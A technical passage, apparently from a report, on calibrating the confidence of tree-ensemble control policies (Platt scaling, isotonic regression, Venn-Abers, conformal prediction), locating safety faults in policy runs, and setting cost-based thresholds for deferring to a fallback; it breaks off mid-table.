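The developer computes the scores of the held-out states and chooses the A and B that make the observed matches and mismatches most probable. To limit overfitting, Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of matches and mismatches. With 86 matches and 14 mismatches, the targets are 0.989 and 0.063. Without this adjustment, the best fit to the table above is A = −6.43 and B = 2.84, which maps scores of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 to probabilities of 0.67, 0.84 and 0.95. These differ slightly from the observed frequencies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.96.

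If the scores were already calibrated, Platt scaling would make them worse, because no choice of its two parameters, A and B, leaves every score unchanged. Beta calibration has a third parameter and can reproduce the original scores.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out states by score and uses their outcomes as starting values. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Suppose five states have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third outcome is lower than the second, so both become 0.5, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The resulting map assigns a probability of 1 to a score of 0.85, based on two states.

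**Venn-Abers prediction** shows how fragile such an answer is. It runs isotonic regression twice for each new state, first adding the state as a mismatch and then as a match. For a new score of 0.85, the outcomes in the first run become 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the new state gets a probability of 0.5. In the second run, it gets a probability of 1. The method returns the interval from 0.5 to 1, which a common formula reduces to 0.625.

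Venn-Abers guarantees that the end of the interval computed with the true outcome is calibrated. When the policy has to act, it is not yet known which end that is, and the guarantee does not cover the single value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration states and the new state is equally probable. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the interval is wide when calibration data are scarce and narrows as more are added. One rule in the *Decision Policies Guide* for the software Calibrated Explanations lets a system act only if the lower end of such an interval exceeds a threshold.

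However, the interval's width depends on how many calibration states had similar scores, and these states may be nothing like the current one. The robot gets the same score at 5 metres per second as at the edge of its training data, so its interval is just as narrow. More generally, all three methods give the same calibrated probability to any two states with the same score. If every tree votes to turn left whether the door is open or closed, calibration cannot distinguish the two cases.

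### Calibrating with out-of-bag trees

The calibration data must not include states that influenced the scores, because the ensemble fits its own training states too well. Setting states aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation avoids this by training several ensembles, each on all but one part of the data, and collecting each ensemble's scores on the part left out of its training.

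A developer can calibrate a forest without a separate calibration set by scoring each training state with only the trees that did not train on it, about 37 out of 100. The average of those trees is the state's out-of-bag score. The developer fits the calibrator to these scores and then applies it to the whole forest's scores. The fit is slightly off because an average of 37 trees is noisier than an average of 100. Even so, in *Random Forest Calibration*, five of the six calibrators had better accuracy, Brier scores and log-loss with out-of-bag scores than with a separate calibration set.

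In controller data, states recorded a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. A tree that didn't train on one state probably trained on its neighbour, so the out-of-bag score looks better than it should. Leaving out whole runs instead of single states solves this. Boosted ensembles have no clean equivalent of the out-of-bag score, even if each tree trains on a random subset, because each later tree learns to correct the combined output of earlier trees, including some that were fitted to the state it left out.

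### Measured gains and failures

Calibration most clearly improved the AdaBoost ensembles tested in 2005, which were badly calibrated to begin with. Both Platt scaling and isotonic regression reduced their log-loss by about 21% and their squared error by about 13%. Across nine kinds of model, Platt scaling did better with fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 calibration examples, while isotonic regression was at least as good with more.

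For forests, the case for a calibrator is weaker. *Random Forest Calibration* tested the methods on 30 two-class data sets, with these averages (lower is better in every column):

| | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default forest, 100 trees | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.34 |
| Forest with tuned settings | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.30 |
| Forest of 500 trees | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.30 |
| Platt scaling | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.29 |
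| Isotonic regression | 0.080 | 0.096 | 1.02 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.31 |

Venn-Abers had the lowest ECE but one of the highest Brier scores. Isotonic regression tripled the log-loss, as expected, because it can return 0 or 1 after seeing a few examples. No calibrator was consistently better than a forest with well-chosen settings or more trees. However, tuning lowered accuracy from 93% to 72% on a data set of EEG recordings. Without that data set, the tuned forest would have had a lower average Brier score than the default one.

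These results help explain why studies disagree about isotonic regression. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) recommends it for most purposes because its ECE was on average 22% better than Platt scaling's in tests that included forests and XGBoost. In the table above, isotonic regression also beats Platt scaling on ECE but has by far the worst log-loss. Log-loss is the more useful measure for a developer who worries about rare, confident mistakes.

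Manokhin and Grønhaug found a similar pattern across all their classifiers. On average, Venn-Abers reduced log-loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression increased it slightly. Platt scaling improved log-loss in only half of the cases, and calibration generally harmed CatBoost. Some of that harm may have occurred because setting data aside for the calibrator left the ensemble with fewer examples to learn from.

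Even successful calibration can leave more than half of the original error. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) applied Platt scaling to forests that predict whether a new employee will stay for 90 days. The average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at a second, and from 6.3 to 3.8 at a third.

### Returning a set of actions

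Split conformal prediction returns a set of actions instead of a probability. It works with any ensemble and any score, and its guarantee holds even if the ensemble's probabilities are wrong. For a forest trained to imitate a teacher, the algorithm is:

1. Set aside n states labelled with the teacher's action.
2. Give each of them the score 1 − p, where p is the forest's probability for the teacher's action. A high score means that the teacher's choice was surprising.
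3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error allowance.
4. In a new state, return every action a for which 1 − p(a) is no larger than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration states and an error allowance of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this is 0.7. The set then contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If the forest gives 0.62 to turning left, 0.33 to turning right and 0.05 to driving forward, the set contains both turns. If the forest gives 0.90 to turning left, the set contains only that action. If it gives 0.25 to each of four actions, the set is empty.

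The guarantee follows from ranking the new state's score, computed with the teacher's true action, together with the 99 others. If the 100 states are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the set contains the teacher's action. In a five-tree forest that counts votes, many scores are equal, which can push coverage well above 90% and make the sets larger than necessary.

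Out-of-bag trees can replace separate calibration states here too, as in *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024). The simple counting argument then has to change, because the forest has trained on the calibration states but not on the new one.

The guarantee is narrower than "90% reliable" suggests:

- It averages over states. The sets may contain the teacher's action every time in the easiest 80% of states and only half the time in the rest.
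- It averages over calibration sets as well. With 99 states, the true coverage of one particular cut-off typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.
- It does not apply separately to sets with a single action. If half of the sets contain one action and are right 80% of the time, and the other half contain two and are always right, the coverage is 90%. A policy that acts alone whenever the set has one member would then be wrong in a fifth of those decisions.
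- It concerns the label. When the teacher steers into a wall, a successful set contains the turn into the wall.

The guarantee would be more useful if it applied to the best action instead of the teacher's, but the data rarely show which action was best. They record what happened after the action someone took, not what would have happened after the others. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) therefore estimates the best action in each state from a separate part of the data, then trains and calibrates on these estimates. Coverage of the truly best action depends on assumptions about how the estimates can be wrong.

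### Why a policy breaks the assumption

A policy's actions affect which states it visits, so coverage calibrated on a teacher's states may not hold when the policy acts. Suppose the calibration states come from a teacher that keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor, where the forest's action sets contain the teacher's choice 92% of the time. The forest steers less precisely, so the robot spends 30% of its time near the walls when the forest controls it. If the action sets there contain the teacher's choice only half of the time, coverage on the forest's own runs is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 79%.

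Collecting new calibration states from the forest's own runs helps only while the policy stays the same. If the robot starts handing over to a person whenever the set contains two actions, the person's choices lead to different states, and the calibration data are out of date again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the safe policy and the calibration depend on each other.

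Successive states are also dependent. A robot that waits at a door for 50 steps contributes 50 nearly identical scores, so a set of 99 calibration states that includes them may provide little more evidence than 50 independent states. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a conformal cut-off to decide when a learner should ask its teacher for help. The paper notes that correlated states and a changing policy both violate exchangeability, and it treats the coverage formula as an idealised reference. The allowance α still controls how often the learner asks, but it no longer bounds an error rate.

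For a fixed policy, a developer can restore exchangeability by treating each run as one data point. If 99 independent runs start from the same distribution and each contributes one randomly chosen state, the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen state of the next run. That still allows an average of 20 misses in a 200-step run. To cover whole runs, the developer can take the highest score in each run and use the 90th smallest of these 99 values as the cut-off. In at least 90% of new runs, every set will then contain the teacher's action. This makes the sets larger, and the guarantee no longer holds if the sets influence what the policy does.

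### Conformal methods for shifted and sequential data

Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration state by how often the new policy visits it relative to the old one, so a state visited three times as often counts three times as much. The method requires an accurate ratio of the two frequencies and a teacher that still chooses the same way in each state. Weighting cannot correct for states that are missing from the calibration data.

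Related methods predict the outcome of a new policy from data collected under an old one. The version in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) allows the choice of action to change but assumes that the distribution of states stays the same. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that this assumption restricts the method to a single step. This is because a policy that acts differently will generally be in a different state after one step.

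Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to data with any dependence between examples. The general method takes too much computation to use, but they derived practical versions for some cases in which a learning system's own choices shift its data.

Another approach limits how far the policy may change. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, meaning one with an acceptable rate of constraint violations, and records its actions and any violations. It then considers mixtures of the safe policy and a new one, in which no action is more than β times as probable as under the safe policy. Reweighting the recorded violations gives an estimate of each mixture's violation rate. The algorithm begins with the most cautious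 mixture and raises β while the estimate, plus a margin, stays within the user's tolerance.

This method bounds a violation rate instead of disagreement with a teacher, which is closer to what a user wants from a controller. It assumes a stable environment and exact action probabilities for both policies, and its basic form averages over a fixed distribution of states. The method is a poor fit for tree-ensemble policies that always take their top action. Each recorded case of that action counts five times if the safe policy takes it 20% of the time, and the records contain no evidence about the action if the safe policy never takes it. The experiments covered medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules, not control. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that if a policy keeps learning from data it collected itself, probability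 ratios for single examples do not explicitly account for the dependence between rounds.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* instead enlarges its safety regions before each policy update. The extra margin is the largest change in the policy's actions multiplied by a constant, which depends on limits on how strongly the robot and the agents around it can react to each other. For a policy with a few discrete actions, switching from left to right in even one state counts as a large change, so the margin could become too wide to be useful.

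Online conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the data and adjusts the cut-off during operation. A simple version with a 10% allowance raises the cut-off by 0.009 whenever the set misses the teacher's action and lowers it by 0.001 whenever the set contains it. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the states shift. The method needs the teacher's answer after each decision, which removes much of the benefit of replacing the teacher. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to occasional answers and has the robot ask for more of them when its uncertainty suggests that the teacher's behaviour has changed. The misses can also cluster in one situation. In a run of 200 steps, a robot could miss on all 20 steps beside a wall and on none of the others, and still meet the 10% target.

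## Whether confident actions are safe actions

Calibration shows how often an ensemble with a given confidence matches its teacher, but not whether its low-confidence decisions are the dangerous ones. No published study appears to have compared confidence directly with safety for a tree-ensemble policy. The groups at Saarland University and KU Leuven that verify and repair these policies report how often the policies fail and how often they reach their goals, but not how confidence relates to either. Both groups presented at ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning (RIPL)* (2025), part of a major conference on automated planning, but no title in its programme concerns confidence. ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning (RIPL; joint with HSRL)* (2026) lists uncertainty estimation among its topics of interest, but no title in its programme concerns confidence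 either. Dmitruka and Freivalds still include uncertainty detection among the guardrails that a deployed power-grid policy would need, alongside hard action filters and contingency checks.

The closest work, *Vehicle lateral control using Machine Learning for automated vehicle guidance* (2023), studies a random forest that steers a simulated car. It reports that the controller was likely to fail when its confidence was low, and that a confidence threshold made it possible to take over from it. This is encouraging, but the forest predicts a steering angle instead of choosing from a list of actions, so an even split among the trees has a different effect. If half the trees steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average angle points straight at it. A policy that chooses between the two turns would take one of them, and either may be harmless.

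### Safe states and faults

Comparing confidence with safety requires a definition of a dangerous decision. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives one that applies to any policy. It starts from a failure condition, such as a truck driving past the end of its road. A run is unsafe if it reaches a state that meets this condition. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever outcomes its actions have, and unsafe otherwise. A state can therefore be unsafe before anything has gone wrong, like that of a car going too fast to brake, an example from Cascioli and colleagues.

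Formally, the value of a policy π in a state s is

- 1 if s meets the failure condition,
- 0 if s is a goal,
- otherwise the maximum of the policy's values over all possible next states.

Because of the maximum, a single bad outcome makes a policy unsafe, however improbable that outcome is. A state is safe if at least one policy has a value of 0 there. A policy does not have to reach the goal, so one that drives in circles forever without failing counts as safe.

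If a policy accelerates towards a wall, it is unsafe in that state and in every earlier state of the run, back to the corner it turned 27 steps before. A fault is the specific decision that lost the chance to avoid failure. The policy makes this decision in a safe state during a run, and at least one possible outcome is an unsafe state.

A simplified version of one of their truck benchmarks shows the difference. At each step, the policy brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes the speed v by −1, 0 or +1. The truck then moves forward by its new speed. To stop from speed v, it needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 positions, which is 3 positions at speed 3. Suppose a run ends like this:

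| Positions left | Speed | Action | Positions left afterwards | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Hold | 4 | No, the truck can still stop |
| 4 | 3 | Hold | 1 | Yes, the truck could have stopped before but not after |
| 1 | 3 | Brake | past the end | No, the state was already unsafe |

The last action before the accident was to brake, which was the best one available. A method that attributes the accident to the final action would identify the wrong decision, and a confidence measure could seem unreliable because it was high when the policy acted correctly.

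Jain and colleagues locate faults in three steps:

1. A search called fuzzing simulates the policy and favours outcomes that seem closer to failure, until it finds an unsafe run.
2. Starting from the end of this run and moving backwards, an algorithm decides for each state whether it is safe.
3. If a state is safe but the policy's action there has an unsafe outcome, the decision is a fault.

The second step is the hard one because it concerns all policies, not just the one under test. The most effective algorithm in the experiments, TarjanSafe, tries the possible actions in a state one after another. It accepts an action if all its outcomes are safe states, which it checks in the same way. If the search returns to a state it is still examining, it has found a loop that might avoid failure forever. It confirms that the loop is safe only after it has finished examining the state where the loop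 began. To prove a state unsafe, it has to rule out every action. Working backwards along the run helps because the algorithm can reuse what it has already found about later states.

TarjanSafe decided almost all individual test states in well under a second. When the team applied it to whole unsafe runs, it found at least one fault in 86% of them, and exactly one in nearly all of these. The policies were neural networks, but the analysis needs only the action that a policy takes, so it works equally well for trees. Cascioli and colleagues used it to repair boosted ensembles. Its main weakness is its worst-case running time. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) prove that this grows exponentially with the number of states. Their own algorithm, iPI, has a polynomial worst case and was about as fast on the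 problems that suit TarjanSafe.

The labels are only as accurate as the model of the environment. If the truck's brakes could fail at any step, they could fail at every step, and a moving truck would be safe only if it was certain to reach its goal before crashing. The fault would then be the decision to set off. Cascioli and colleagues acknowledge that a task can require some risk, such as crossing a road where a meteorite might land. Their benchmarks include an icy road on which the truck may slip past its packages whatever it does. A run there can fail without containing a fault, because it may never pass through a safe state.

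### Confidence and danger in all four combinations

Confidence describes how the trees choose between actions, and a fault is about where the chosen action can lead. Each level of confidence can therefore occur with each kind of decision:

| | Harmless decision | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | Driving forward along an open corridor | Steering into a wall on the left, as the teacher always did |
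| **Unsure** | Turning left or right around a post, with room for both | Overloading a power line after two others have failed, with no such case in the training data |

People who use confidence as a sign of safety are thinking of the top left cell, where actions are confident and safe, and the bottom right cell, where they are neither. The earlier case, in which every tree copies its teacher's mistake, belongs in the top right cell, where actions are confident but unsafe.

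A policy can also be confident and wrong even if its teacher never made a mistake. *SOS* (2019) addresses this problem in decision trees that store controllers with known safe actions. Each leaf covers many recorded states, and the usual rule would select an action that is allowed in most of them. *SOS* rejects this rule because the action may be unsafe in the others. It keeps an action only if it is allowed in every recorded state in the leaf, and it must split the tree until each leaf has such an action. Ordinary forests don't have this requirement. If holding speed is right in 95 of a leaf's 100 training states, the leaf gives it a score of 0.95, even in the five states where it is wrong.

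The truck example shows that no function of the leaves can fix this. If no tree has a threshold between 4 and 7 positions left, the two states in which the truck held its speed have the same output configuration. Every measure computed from the leaves is then identical for both, even though holding speed was harmless with 7 positions left and a fault with 4 left.

The tie in the bottom left cell would trigger a false alarm, since a tie there is harmless as long as the policy keeps to its choice. But near a tie, a small change in the state can reverse the decision, so the robot might turn left, then right, then left again, getting closer to the post with each step. Each turn is harmless while the robot still has room to change direction and clear the post, so the fault occurs at the last step where it could have done so.

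### What a wrong action costs

Confidence also doesn't measure how much is at stake. An ensemble can be unsure about a choice that hardly matters, or nearly sure about one where a mistake would be fatal. VIPER, an algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), measures the stakes separately as it trains a decision tree to imitate a teacher that estimates action values.

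Ordinary imitation counts every departure from the teacher as one error. VIPER starts instead from the value loss of an action,

value loss(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the action's value if the teacher takes over afterwards, and V(s) is the state's value if the teacher acts from the start. If one adds up the expected value loss at each step of the student's runs, the result is exactly the amount by which the student's expected total reward falls short of the teacher's. Mistakes with a small value loss are therefore cheap even when they are frequent. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to

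w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the value loss of the worst action. It also runs the student and has the teacher label the states that the student reaches, so that the training data include situations the teacher would have avoided.

In the following example, a crash costs 100 units of reward:

| State | Left | Right | Forward | Gap between the best two | VIPER's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
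| Post ahead | 9 | 9 | −100 | 0 | 109 |
| Crash unavoidable | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

VIPER gives the last two states different weights, even though their score gaps are the same. The weight is highest where the action determines whether the robot crashes, and zero where the action no longer matters. The definition of a fault similarly applies only while failure is avoidable.

The resemblance is limited because the value loss is an average, whereas a fault depends on the worst outcome. If an action leads to a crash once in a thousand times and to a value of 9 otherwise, its value loss is only 0.11, but it is still a fault if a safe alternative exists. The weight also depends on the worst action, even if no student would take it. For example, w(s) is high throughout an easy motorway drive because the car can always swerve into the barrier. Finally, the values are the teacher's, so if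 they don't reflect the danger of a wall, the states beside it will get a low weight.

Weighting by value loss also changes what confidence means. Suppose a leaf holds 90 open-floor states, in which the teacher drives forward, and 10 states with a post ahead, in which the teacher turns left. Without weights, left turns make up 10% of the leaf. With VIPER's weights, they make up 10 × 109 / (10 × 109 + 90 × 1) = 92%. The leaf now selects the left turn, which is the safer choice because the leaf contains both kinds of state. But the score of 0.92 no longer estimates how often the teacher turns left in those states. To make it estimate that frequency, a developer has to calibrate it on unweighted data.

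### A fair test

Fault analysis and confidence measures both exist for tree ensembles, so the missing study would need no new methods. It could proceed as follows:

1. Run the finished policy from randomly drawn start states and record every decision. Fuzzing is unsuitable for collecting this sample, because it looks for unsafe runs and would make faults seem far more common than they are.
2. Label each decision as a fault or as harmless by fault analysis. Set aside decisions in states that were already unsafe, since no action there can be a fault. If the analysis runs out of time, record the label as unknown, not as harmless.
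3. Leave out states with only one possible action, and rank the remaining decisions by confidence.
4. Report the AUROC, and for a threshold chosen on other runs, the precision and the number of missed faults.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen fault has lower confidence than a randomly chosen harmless decision, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are faults. Missed faults are faults with confidence above the threshold.

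Labelling decisions by whether the policy completes its task would not test whether confident actions are safe, although it would be easier. *CORE-RL* (2026) evaluated a neural driving policy over 10,000 simulated episodes. The policy had no task failures, but it had a safety failure in 20% of episodes. Under one disturbance, task failures rose to 58% while safety failures fell to 15%. (The confidence in that paper's full title is statistical confidence in the failure rate, not the policy's confidence in its actions.) Task completion and safety also differ for tree ensembles. On one version of the Airbus logistics benchmark, Cascioli and colleagues' initial policy reached the goal in 85% of simulated runs, although at least one possible run from every start state was unsafe. On their transport benchmark, the policy was unsafe from only 2.3% of start states but never reached the goal.

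The final outcome of each run is also a poor label. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a study of acrobatic humanoid robots, points out that such a label can mark a state as lost only once the outcome is settled, which is often too late for the robot to land upright. The label also depends on which policy is acting. Under the strongest simulated disturbances, the robot's normal policy completed only 15% of its manoeuvres, but a second policy, trained to break off the manoeuvre, returned the robot to a standing position in 62% of the states handed to it. Labels based on the normal policy's outcomes would count many recoverable states as hopeless. Fault analysis avoids this because it is based on what any policy could still achieve.

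Jain and colleagues also offer an analysis that requires less computation. It checks whether the policy could stay safe by changing at most one decision per run, and it disproves safety faster because it has fewer alternatives to rule out. However, a state that fails this stricter requirement may still be safe, and the analysis more often reports several faults on the same run. Researchers would have to report which version they used to produce their labels.

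Confidence should also be compared with simpler measures. Jain and colleagues guided their fuzzing with an estimate of how far the state variables were from meeting the failure condition. In the benchmarks with random outcomes where fuzzing found any unsafe runs, fuzzing guided by this crude distance found many more of them than unguided sampling. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, searched for states where neural policies act suboptimally, guided by the shape of the run that follows each state. In their version of the Airbus benchmark, searching for runs with detours raised the share of test states confirmed as suboptimal from 36% to 52%, but in another domain it lowered the share from 11% to 5%. Neither method uses the policy's scores. If distance to failure ranks faults as well as the trees' vote share does, the vote share adds nothing.

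A worked example shows why the AUROC is not enough. Among 10,000 decisions, 100 are faults. A threshold on confidence flags 80 of the faults and 10% of the harmless decisions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless decisions | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged decisions are faults, a precision of 7.5%. The AUROC, calculated from just the flagged and unflagged groups, is 0.85, which looks much better. Precision is low because harmless decisions outnumber faults by 99 to 1. If only 10 of the 10,000 decisions were faults and the threshold worked equally well, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the precision would be 0.8%.

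Low precision does not make the flags worthless. Suppose a fallback replaces every flagged decision with a safe one. The fault rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per decision. Over a run of 50 decisions, if faults occur independently, the probability of at least one fault falls from

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = about 10%.

The fallback would act about five times per run, nearly always unnecessarily. Flagging the same number of decisions at random would reduce the risk only to 36%. The threshold may be worth using if the false alarms add five seconds of computation to each run, but it may not be if they require five calls to a human operator.

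The assumption of independence matters too. Jain and colleagues usually found a single fault per unsafe run. If the 10,000 decisions form 200 runs of 50 and the 100 faults occur in different runs, the threshold reduces the share of runs with a fault from half to 10%. But if the 20 faults it misses all occur beside the same wall, a robot whose route passes that wall is in as much danger as before. In *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues distinguish scores that rank recorded behaviour from scores that decide whether a robot may act. Average accuracy is enough for ranking, but a score that decides whether a robot may act must not be badly wrong even in a rare region, because the robot may end up there.

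With only two levels of confidence, the AUROC has a simple form:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of faults that are unsure − share of harmless decisions that are unsure).

In the example, this is ½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.85. Now suppose 70 of the 100 faults are copied habits, on which all trees agree, and 40% of the harmless decisions are near-ties. The AUROC is then ½ + ½ × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.45, so low confidence would be a slightly worse sign of danger than a coin toss. How useful a confidence measure is therefore depends on how many faults come from copied habits and coarse leaves, and how many from unfamiliar states.

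### Results from neural and robot policies

Without such a test for tree ensembles, the available evidence comes mostly from neural networks. It suggests that a policy's own confidence often measures how familiar a situation is. Wan and colleagues regard this as the central limitation of methods that check a robot policy using its own signals, such as its uncertainty about its next action or the similarity of its current observations to the training data. A high score means that the behaviour appears reliable or familiar by these measures, so a failure that resembles the training data can also score highly. They find a similar trade-off across the whole field: the fewer resources a judgement takes and the more often it is made, the less information it gives about the task. This conclusion comes from reading many studies, not from measuring how often confident policies fail.

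Some methods aim at familiarity by design. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) trains several neural networks to estimate action values for a car and measures their disagreement by

c_v(s, a) = standard deviation of the networks' values / mean of their values.

The car may take an action only if c_v is below a threshold. The paper recommends a threshold that accepts combinations of state and action from the training distribution and rejects all others. This can stop the car from acting on estimates that have no training data behind them. But if all the networks overestimate the value of a familiar but dangerous manoeuvre, the criterion still allows it. The measure also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Estimates of 9, 10 and 11 give a c_v of 0.08. Subtracting 9 from each raises c_v to 0.82, although the ranking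 of actions and the disagreement between the networks stay the same.

A measure taken one decision at a time can rank policies in the wrong order once they control their own inputs. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) examined robot policies whose readings of the world contain errors. In recorded situations, some policies barely changed their actions when the readings were wrong, which made them look robust. When the policies acted for themselves, none stayed robust to a persistent error. Among 16 policies of one type on one task, those that had looked most robust succeeded least often, even with perfect readings. The rank correlation between sensitivity to errors and success was 0.93. The paper does not claim that low sensitivity caused the failures, because the amount of noise in training varied along with it and also predicted success. Robustness to wrong readings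 is also a different property from confidence, but the result is a reason not to validate any measure on recorded states alone, for example by checking a forest's vote shares only on the teacher's runs.

*Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* compared ensembles of randomised trees with ensembles drawn from the Bayesian distribution over trees, given the data. In classification, their average accuracy was similar, but the Bayesian ensembles made far fewer high-confidence errors. Two tree policies that match their teacher equally often could therefore differ greatly in how many mistakes a confidence threshold would catch.

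### The best case for confidence

Low confidence is most likely to indicate danger when the teacher acts safely in the states it visited, the trees can represent its behaviour accurately, and accidents happen mainly after the policy enters states missing from the training data. Most faulty actions then have low confidence, provided that the measure falls where training data is lacking. The vote share of a forest often does not fall in such states.

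*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) builds on this connection. A safety filter is a program that overrides a robot's action when it predicts a failure. The filters in this paper use a world model, a neural network that has learned how actions change a scene. In unfamiliar situations, such a filter may classify a risky state as safe with too much confidence. The paper therefore treats the world model's epistemic uncertainty as a sign of a possible hazard. Its method sets an uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, then works out which actions could lead either to a known failure or to a state above the threshold. The robot can therefore avoid unfamiliar states before it reaches them, whereas a threshold on the current action's confidence responds only once the robot is in one.

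Uncertainty can also help during training. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety critic, a model that estimates future penalties for unsafe behaviour. The method makes the policy more or less cautious depending on how uncertain the critic's estimates are, and improves the critic where it has too little data. The method reduced safety violations by about 40% without lowering rewards.

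In both cases, the uncertainty is in a model's prediction of what will happen or how dangerous it will be. A forest's vote share measures uncertainty about which action to take. The trees can agree on an action even when the forest contains no information about the danger, so these successes are better evidence for measuring uncertainty about safety than for using vote share to judge safety.

Methods that learn from failures show the same pattern. Wan and colleagues describe SAFE, which trains a small predictor on a robot policy's internal signals from both successful and failed runs. The predictor learns from the outcomes of these runs which signals precede failure. SAFE's conformal threshold limits false alarms as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs, but this guarantee may not hold on new tasks.

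*Continue, Abort, or Fall* goes further by training its predictor on whether the robot can still recover. In 13 trials, the predictor flagged all five failures, on average 0.54 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms in the eight successes. This is promising, but five failures are too few to statistically rule out a miss rate as high as 45%. Tree ensembles can also be used this way. *SMARLA* (2023) trains a separate random forest to predict safety violations, so any disagreement among its trees is about whether a violation will occur.

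## Deciding at run time when to let the policy act

Once confidence is calibrated, a developer can set the minimum confidence at which the policy may act. Below that threshold, control passes to a fallback, such as a person, a planner or a simpler controller. The right threshold depends on how serious a wrong action would be, how much time and other resources the fallback uses, and how often the fallback is wrong.

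### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong action causes an average harm H, using the fallback costs c, and the fallback is always right. If the calibrated confidence in the chosen action is q, the action is wrong with probability 1 − q. Letting the policy act is cheaper when

(1 − q) · H < c, which is the same as q > 1 − c/H.

If a wrong action does 50 units of harm and deferring does 1, the policy should act only if its confidence is above 1 − 1/50 = 0.98.

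If the fallback is wrong with probability f, deferring has an expected loss of c + f · H, and the threshold falls to 1 − c/H − f. A fallback that is wrong in 1% of decisions therefore lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.97.

The harm and the confidence have to refer to the same kind of error. For an ensemble calibrated against its teacher, an error is any departure from the teacher's action. If one departure in ten causes a harm of 50 and the rest cause none, the average harm is 5 and the threshold drops to 0.80. A dangerous action that the ensemble copied from its teacher counts as correct, so the calculation leaves out its harm.

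The harm from a wrong action also varies by state. VIPER's weight, the value lost by taking the worst action, gives a rough upper limit on that harm. In the earlier robot example, the weight was 1 on open floor and 109 with a post ahead. If deferring loses 1 unit of value, the policy can always act on open floor, but in front of the post it should act only when its confidence is above 0.99.

A strict threshold can prevent the policy from ever acting. In a forest of 20 trees, a vote share above 0.98 requires all the trees to agree. If even unanimous decisions are wrong 3% of the time, none of them meets a requirement of 98% accuracy. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a similar result for policies that combined learned rules with a fallback controller. When each rule needed a confidence of at least 0.90, so few rules qualified that the fallback made every held-out decision.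 The researchers then lowered the minimum to 0.70 and tried no other values.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage here is the share of decisions that the policy makes itself, and risk is the error rate among those decisions. (For conformal sets, coverage was the share of sets that contain the teacher's action.) Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

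Suppose a 20-tree forest makes 50 errors in 1,000 held-out decisions:

| Vote share | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
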